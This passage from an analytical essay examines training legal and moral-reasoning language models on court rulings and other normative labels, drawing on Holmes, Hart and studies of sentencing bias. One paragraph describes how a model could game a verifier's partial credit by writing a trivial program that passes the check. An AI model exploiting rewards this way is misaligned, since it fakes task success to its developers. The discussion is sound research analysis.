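The researchers also found that more accurate models were more biased, and they suggest that models learn the courts' biases along with their patterns. Random variation could also explain this result. A model whose answers vary a lot predicts sentences badly, and the variation makes its biases harder to detect. They found fewer biases in the models with less consistent answers, which fits this explanation.

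The models' predictions also missed the real sentence by about 65 months on average, or 219% of its length. A prediction that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so the models must often have proposed much longer sentences than the courts did. Training on rulings would probably reduce this harshness, so it can remove some of a model's existing leanings while adding those of the courts.

Rosen and Culotta's network allows a cleaner test of where a leaning comes from, because its representation of race comes entirely from training on the city's records and not from general internet text. When Rosen and Culotta altered the attributes of cases, the predictions changed most with the number of earlier cases against the defendant and less with race. Even a strong response to race wouldn't prove that the judges were biased, because race may correlate with something the records omit, such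 as the strength of the evidence.

### The same model before and after training

The strongest evidence of inheritance would come from testing the same model before and after training on rulings. The closest published comparisons concern the tendency to convict. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that the facts in written judgments are often narrated with a bias toward guilt, so models trained on them adopt the prosecution's point of view.

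One legal model behaved as this argument would predict. *Beyond Guilt* (2024) tested DISC-LawLLM, a language model fine-tuned for legal work, on cases where the defendant was guilty and cases where the defendant wasn't, because an element of the offence was missing, the act was lawful, or the defendant wasn't culpable. The model was right in 61% of the guilty cases and none of the others. The paper attributes this to the fine-tuning, but the result alone doesn't show how the model would have done without it.

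Wang and colleagues tested the same models before and after fine-tuning. In the tests for shortcuts, their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B found charges established on too little evidence even more often than the original model did. The same happened with GLM-4-9B, whose rate of unsupported findings of guilt rose from 84% to 97% on one of the two outside collections.

These figures are only weak evidence that the models inherited this tendency from courts. Before any legal training, both models already found most of the unsupported charges established, so the rulings can't be the main cause. A language model had also rewritten half of the training cases to make the charge fail, so the models didn't train only on convictions. Training on actual rulings, which are nearly all convictions in collections like CAIL2018, could produce a larger shift, but Wang and colleagues didn't try it.

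They tried to remove the tendency with a method called PROSE, which uses pairs of cases the model already decides correctly to find how its internal activity differs between a supported charge and an unsupported one. It then makes a single small change to the model's parameters, with limits meant to protect correct findings of guilt. On the two outside collections, unsupported findings by the original Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 46% and from 63% to 50%. But the model also rejected about 14% of the charges that the facts supported on both collections, compared with 3% to 4% before.

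When Wang and colleagues lowered the model's score for guilt by the same amount in every case, enough to correct as many errors as PROSE did, 17.5% of its correct findings of guilt became wrong, compared with 8.5% with PROSE. A developer therefore can't remove a bias by subtracting a constant without introducing new errors, and the same problem may arise when a model gives one group sentences that are too long.

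### The experiment that is missing

All of these before-and-after results come from supervised fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have published a fairness test of the same model before and after training with a reward based on the outcomes of rulings.

A developer could run such an experiment by adding a bias of known size to the training labels. The developer would add a randomly assigned, legally irrelevant detail to the facts of each training case, such as whether the defendant has rural or urban registration. One copy of a model would train on the courts' real sentences, and a second copy would train on the same cases with every rural defendant's sentence lengthened by 20%. Because the detail is random, it can't be a proxy for any real difference between the defendants.

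Both copies would then answer pairs of new cases that differ only in the registration. If the first copy gave rural defendants sentences 1% longer and the second gave them sentences 13% longer, the model would have inherited (13 − 1)/20, or 60%, of the planted leaning. The developer should test both copies after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, because imitation might pass on most of the leaning before the reward has any effect. Averaging several answers to each case would keep random variation from hiding a small gap. The cases should also have fairly long sentences, because 20% of seven months is 1.4 months, and a model that answers in whole months can barely express that difference.

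A third copy could train on the altered sentences with the registration deleted from the facts. If that copy treated both groups alike in the paired test but gave everyone longer sentences, deleting the registration would have spread the bias to all defendants instead of removing it.

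## Predicting a court and judging a case

Calling longer sentences for rural defendants a bias assumes a standard for judging courts other than what courts do. Legal philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether the law contains such a standard or is simply what courts do. If the law is what courts do, a ruling is the correct label by definition. If courts can get the law wrong, a ruling is only evidence of the correct label and can sometimes be misleading.

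### Law as prophecy

The classic statement that law is what courts do comes from *The Path of the Law* (1897) by Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts. Holmes observed that people pay lawyers to predict when judges will use the force of the state against them. By law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He advised students to look at it as a bad man would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of prison. To the man who took the laptop, the law of theft is a prediction of how many months his sentence will be.

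Holmes also offered a way to tell which facts matter. A lawyer doesn't mention that a client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the court would act the same way whatever the client wore. The word "night" is just as irrelevant in a theft case, so a model that relies on this shortcut has learned the law badly even by Holmes's standard. But if rural registration really does lengthen sentences, a lawyer who ignored it would give a rural client a poor forecast. Under the prediction theory, the courts' biases are therefore part of the law.

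Holmes's prediction theory of law doesn't quite justify the usual reward, which favours naming the most likely ruling. A client needs to know how likely each ruling is, so a lawyer would be better served by a model trained on the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities.

Holmes recommended predicting courts, as his "bad man" does, only for learning and understanding the law, not for deciding cases. He thought judges choose between competing social interests, often without noticing, and had neglected their duty to weigh those interests openly. One of his examples was the distinction between stealing property and keeping property entrusted by its owner. The harm is the same, but early law did little more than prevent violent taking, and the two crimes stayed separate. In some places a thief could still escape by arguing that the prosecutor had charged the wrong crime. A model rewarded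 for naming the court's charge learns to apply this distinction, whose form Holmes attributed to history and not to any present purpose.

### A scorer can be final and wrong

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, that the prediction theory at best describes what clients and their advisers say about the law. Judges who ask what the law requires can't be asking what the court will do, because they are the court. A trial judge could try to predict the appeal court, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict. John Finnis quotes Hart as saying that a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

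Hart explains the difference with a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Then they appoint an official scorer, and the score becomes whatever the scorer says, in the sense that no player can overturn it. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

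Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game the scorer can't make a mistake, and a player who states the score can only be predicting what the scorer will say. A program that gives a model 1 point for matching the scorer and 0 otherwise would work the same way in both games. Whatever they believe about law, developers who train on rulings in this way treat the court as the scorer in scorer's discretion.

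The harm depends on how often the scorer errs and on which plays. Hart accepts that a game can survive isolated bad rulings, but says that if they become frequent, the players are no longer playing the same game. Similarly, scattered errors harm training less than consistent errors about one kind of play.

Hart accepts that people can often predict courts reliably, and compares this to predicting that chess players will move the bishop diagonally. The prediction rests on knowing that the players accept a rule. A model could make the same prediction from seeing thousands of bishop moves alone. Hart distinguishes an adult player from a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square by the fact that the adult will justify the move by the rule and criticise anyone who breaks it.

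That suggests an experiment on legal models. Before and after training a model on rulings, a developer could show it invented judgments that plainly misapply a statute, such as a five-year sentence for stealing a 4,000-yuan laptop with no aggravating circumstances, and ask whether the court was right. If the model objected less often after training, the reward would have made it better at predicting the scorer and worse at applying the rule.

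### Why past rulings count as law

Hart noted that a court's decisions can become law, while a scorer's rulings don't bind anyone in later games. The best defence of outcome rewards starts from this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that, under a system of precedent, a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, and may also follow one by analogy because the cases are similar. Once the courts have settled a question, predicting the next ruling and stating the law correctly give the same answer.

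*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) illustrates this with a model of precedent by the philosopher John Horty. A bylaw bans vehicles from a park, and a court rules that the ban covers mopeds, because a moped has a motor and can go fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The decision ranks danger above recreation. A later court must ban a motorised scooter that poses the same danger, and it can't ban a child's tricycle, which poses none. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way, and its decision will extend the ranking. A legal reasoning model that learned the whole ranking from thousands of rulings would have learned the law.

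But an outcome reward conveys only part of that ranking, because the ranking comes from the court's reasons and the reward contains only the result. A ban on mopeds would also fit a rule against two wheels or against noise. Hart describes a similar problem for a boy whose father takes off his hat in church and tells him to do the same. The boy has to guess whether it matters that his father used his left hand or put the hat under the seat. More examples help, but they can't separate features that always occur together. The issue trees that Lee and colleagues built from Korean judgments come closer to teaching the reasons.

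Courts also don't give every past decision equal weight. According to Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an earlier decision has no force as an analogy if a court finds that it lacks a convincing rationale. A program that compares only the results of past cases gives a carefully reasoned ruling and a careless one the same weight. Developers could partly correct this by giving more weight to rulings that higher courts have upheld.

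A settled legal answer can change. In a case that Heydari and Leowald mention, an American appeals court ruled that a dredge was not legally a vessel, treating the question as settled by an earlier decision that a similar construction platform was not one. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the judgment and held that the dredge was a vessel. A model trained on the appeals court's rulings would have received full reward for the answer that the Supreme Court rejected.

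The defence from precedent is weakest in China, where most of these models are trained. Chinese courts don't treat ordinary judgments as binding, and a seven-month sentence for one theft doesn't set a rule for the next. Such a sentence is more like a scorer's ruling than an English precedent. Yet reinforcement learning improved Dai and colleagues' model most on prison terms.

### Where matching and judging come apart

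Hart imagines someone bringing an electric toy car into the park. The people who wrote the bylaw chose quiet over cars and buses, but they never decided between quiet and children's play. The court has to make that choice, and until it does, people can often offer only "a guarded prediction". If the court admits the toy car, an outcome reward will favour rollouts that predicted this over equally sound ones that didn't. Such cases may be rare for vehicles in parks, but a judge makes this kind of choice whenever they pick a prison term within the legal range.

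Settled injustice poses the opposite problem, because the ruling is easy to predict. If courts consistently misread a statute, a lawyer can still criticise them on legal grounds, as Hart insists. If they correctly apply a bad statute, a model that agrees with them has the law right, and only a moral argument can show what is wrong. Holmes remarked that courts do enforce wrong statutes, though people would disagree about which ones are wrong. In both cases, a model that agrees with the courts earns the highest possible reward, so developers can't detect the problem from its score.

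Where courts are divided, matching them favours the majority even if the law permits both answers or the minority has read it correctly.

An experiment from early 2025 shows that following the law and matching judges can conflict. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy didn't, the same pattern earlier found in law students. The judges had responded to sympathy instead. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it act more like the judges, without success.

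An outcome reward based on those judges' decisions might have succeeded by teaching the model to give more weight to sympathy and less to precedent. It is debatable whether that would be an improvement. According to a *Washington Post* article quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom". The reward can't settle which, because it would train the model to decide as the judges do in either case.

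### What a prediction tells a judge

Some people have proposed that judges consult such models to make their decisions more consistent. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that a judge learns almost nothing from a prediction alone. If a program predicts that a worker will win a claim, and 80% of its earlier predictions of this kind came true, we can't conclude that a typical judge would allow this claim with a probability of 80% unless nothing else about the case matters.

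Bex and Prakken compare the situation to drawing a ball from an urn in which 80% of the balls are red and the rest blue. With no other information, 80% is the right estimate for red. But if the person who filled the urn put the red balls in first and the blue ones on top, without shaking it, someone who draws from the top should expect blue. Judges who have read the file are in the same position, because they know things that the percentage doesn't reflect. The program may be nearly always right in easy cases and often wrong in hard ones, and the judge has to study the case to find out which kind it is. By then, they say, the judge can ignore the prediction.

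This objection is strong against relying on the percentage alone, but weaker against using the prediction as a second opinion. If a judge is about to dismiss a claim and learns that a program with a good record predicts the opposite, the judge has a reason to reread the file. Bex and Prakken answer that nobody has shown how a judge should combine the two, and that judges may feel pressure to agree with the program or may stop thinking hard. Such pressure is plausible. *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?* (Prakken, 2024) quotes a Dutch judge who expected in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they departed from an algorithm's prediction.

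Predicting a court's decision and judging a case are different tasks, so a program that correctly predicts a legally wrong decision counts as successful. As Bex and Prakken write, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." This is why the common argument that a program need only be better than people, as with software that detects skin cancer, does not carry over to courts. The software and the doctor do the same task, and a microscope can show which of them was right.

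They also describe what would happen if every judge had to follow the same program. Its accuracy would rise to 100%, and its predictions would tend to become the law whether or not anyone could justify them. If a new model were then trained on those rulings, its labels would be the previous model's answers, so the reward would measure agreement with an older model. This could begin to happen, to a lesser degree, as soon as some judges followed a model's suggestions.

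Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021), see no objection in principle to judges always following the program if research shows that this reduces their mistakes over many cases and the legal system's main goal is a low long-run error rate, as a bank's is with loans. But they think most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case. The research would also need a way to identify mistaken rulings, which a score for matching the courts can't provide.

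Bex and Prakken conclude that an explanation in legal terms could help a judge, who should assess it on its content rather than on the program's accuracy. Most of the programs they were writing about couldn't produce one. Models like JPO can, and Kang and colleagues' experts approved much of their reasoning. But Bex and Prakken also want evidence that people decide better with the explanations in front of them. Prakken gives the example of Tessec, a rule-based program that Dutch officials used to decide on social benefits. Errors appeared in 34 of 50 cases before its introduction and in 18 of 50 afterwards. A comparable trial of a model trained on rulings, with judges or lawyers, would be more informative about its usefulness than another point of accuracy.

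### Rewarding a reading of the statute

If rulings are the wrong standard, a developer could reward a model for getting the statute right, as Heydari and Leowald propose. Their model would translate a statute into a program written in an extension of Catala, a programming language for law. Like a statute, a Catala program states a general rule and then lists exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If no exception applies but the general rule does, it returns the rule's result. It reports a conflict if two exceptions apply at once, and a gap if nothing applies.

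A small, separate program, the kernel, then checks the translation. It confirms that every operation applies to the right kind of object, which rules out adding a date to a sum of money, and it looks for gaps and conflicts. It can also test a general requirement, such as that nobody owes a negative amount of tax, by searching for a case that breaks it. If a sound search procedure proves that no such case exists, the requirement holds for every possible input. The model trains with GRPO. A translation earns full reward if it passes both the kernel's check and a set of test cases, partial reward if it passes only the kernel's check, and none if it fails that check.

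Deadlines in German law show where this works best, because a program can calculate them correctly every time. A period that starts with an event runs from the following day. If a one-month period would end on a date that doesn't exist, it ends on the last day of the month, and if that is a weekend or a public holiday, it moves to the next working day. So if a letter that arrived on 31 January 2026 started a one-month period, the period would end on 28 February, but because that is a Saturday, the deadline is Monday 2 March.

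A program could derive from the statute and the official thresholds that a 4,000-yuan laptop falls in the lowest sentencing band, but it couldn't derive the seven-month sentence or decide whether brushing past the van's owner counts as violence. Heydari and Leowald accept this limit. For questions that turn on judgment, such as whether an activity is "economic in nature" under American constitutional law, their kernel would check only that the argument addresses every required factor in the right order, and the language model would still supply the answers.

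The proposed system has not been built or tested, so the evidence cited for it is indirect. In one study, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still encode the wrong rule. More encouragingly, work with Catala uncovered an error in the software that France uses to calculate family benefits.

Heydari and Leowald call their reward non-gameable in the relevant sense, because a sound checker can't approve what it can't certify. But a model could still exploit the partial credit for passing the check. If seven of eight rollouts attempt a difficult statute and each makes one small type error, while the eighth writes a trivial program that passes the check but fails every test, GRPO will strongly reinforce the trivial program, however small the partial credit. Heydari and Leowald also plan to score how well each translation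 mirrors the statute's structure and meaning, which should limit this exploit if those scores have enough weight.

The larger difficulty is translating the statute into a program. If the program states the wrong rule, the kernel will still verify the wrong conclusions that follow from it, as Heydari and Leowald acknowledge. The test cases come from legal commentary and worked examples, and experts write the first translations and correct the hard ones. Commentators therefore take on the authority that rulings had in the other systems. One advantage is that a mistaken reading sits in a few lines of code beside the statute, where a lawyer can find it and correct it for every case at once, whereas a mistake shared by many rulings is scattered across thousands of judgments.

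### Rewards for moral reasoning

Moral questions often have no court ruling to match and no statute to translate. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning still works on such questions. They expected it to do poorly because a moral dilemma can have several defensible answers and ordinary methods tend to settle on one. So they compared it with FlowRL, which tries to produce each kind of high-scoring answer in proportion to its reward.

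They used MoReBench, a collection of moral problems with criteria that people wrote for judging the answers. One part contains everyday dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a given ethical theory. The reward is

r = (weight of good criteria met / total weight of good criteria) − (weight of faults committed / total weight of faults)

The table shows the average score of a single answer on this scale, which runs from −1 to 1. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

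| Model and problems | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dilemmas | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, theories | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, theories | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning doesn't require a method that preserves diversity. DAPO beat FlowRL in every row of their results, but FlowRL also beat plain GRPO in every row, so the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as whether it preserved diversity.

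The score is quite far from a measure of moral correctness. People wrote the criteria, and GPT-5 judged whether sample answers met them. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-5's judgments and used it to give the rewards. Its judgments matched GPT-5's 87% of the time for dilemmas and 69% for theories. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether GPT-5 or the small model scored the final answers. If the small model did, some of the gain could come from learning what it tends to score highly.

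The trained models' answers also became very similar. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger has to decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six sampled answers, two from each of three training methods, all listed the interests at stake and the pros and cons of two options, then recommended an honest but constructive review and a private word to the brand. Zhang and colleagues found that high-scoring answers clustered more tightly for moral problems than for mathematics problems, and they infer that good moral answers follow a few appropriate frameworks. But the criteria reward covering many considerations, so a format that mentions all of them will score well whatever the dilemma. Zhang and colleagues do limit their conclusion to the current way of constructing the reward.

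Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* when such a model's behaviour can be called moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies what morality, law, self-interest and other sources of norms have in common. An action can be legally right and good for the person who does it but morally wrong, so calling behaviour moral requires a specifically moral standard. In reinforcement learning, the natural place for that standard is a separate moral reward function. An action is then morally right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation.

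One system that fails this test plays the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts. It inferred a reward from demonstrations by players who spared the ghosts, and that reward combined game points with a penalty for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this combination represents neither morality nor success in the game, so there is no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral.

By the same reasoning, a model rewarded solely for matching rulings could at most count as legally right, and only if the rulings are legally right. JPO's reward also has the Pac-Man problem. It combines points for matching the court with points for format and for resembling typical cases, so a model that earned the maximum would be best by a standard that no lawyer holds.

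Knoks and Slavkovik's test also sets a low bar because it can show whether the word "moral" has a definite meaning for a system, but not whether the standard is any good. In one of their examples, a program is uncertain whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, and in one possible situation killing three people earns the highest reward. They accept that, by that reward function, killing is the morally right thing to do there, though they call the moral theory behind it very odd. To show that the standard is good, someone has to defend the labels.

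They also object that a single number can't represent different kinds of reason. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation a promise may outweigh someone's welfare, so no fixed ranking of the two works. A judge must justify a decision, and a system that can only report that it maximised its reward hasn't done so.

### Votes, professional codes and crowd verdicts

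Developers could use the same training method with other normative labels, such as the result of a vote, a disciplinary panel's decision or the verdict of an online crowd. The training mathematics and its weaknesses would stay the same, but the reason for treating the label as correct would change.

A vote on where to build a playground comes closest to scorer's discretion. The voters may choose badly, but they aren't applying a rule that they could misread, so the result is the right label for what they chose. It doesn't show what they should have chosen. Votes have one practical advantage over most rulings, because they come with numbers that a developer can use to train a model to forecast the split. The defence from precedent doesn't apply here, since next year's voters aren't bound by this year's vote.

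Professional codes resemble statutes, and a panel that disciplines doctors or engineers resembles a court. Hart's distinction between a final decision and a correct one applies fully to these panels. A program can also be checked against the text of a code, but only for the parts that state definite requirements, such as how long to keep records. Many codes instead require reasonable care, and Hart shows why nobody can specify in advance everything that involves. For example, a careful driver stops, looks and listens at a crossing, unless a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Panels also see mainly the cases that someone complained about, so their decisions would teach a model little about ordinary good practice.

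Crowd verdicts have the weakest claim to authority. In the best-known collections, people judge whether the behaviour in a short story was acceptable. One of these, Scruples, covers 32,000 real-life anecdotes. Nobody has appointed the crowd to decide anything, its members have no duty to apply a common rule, and no later crowd has to follow its verdicts. Holmes's reason for caring about predictions doesn't apply either, since a client needs to know what a judge will do only because the judge can send people to prison, and a crowd has no such power.

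Zhang and colleagues argue that such collections transfer poorly to reinforcement learning because their labels are sparse and subjective, often a bare yes or no, so they chose MoReBench for its detailed criteria. Detailed criteria give the model more to learn from, but someone still has to write them and choose the weights. A developer who uses crowd labels can accurately describe the result as a model that predicts what a particular group of people will approve of. Claiming that the model identifies what is right would also require an argument that this group is a good judge of that.
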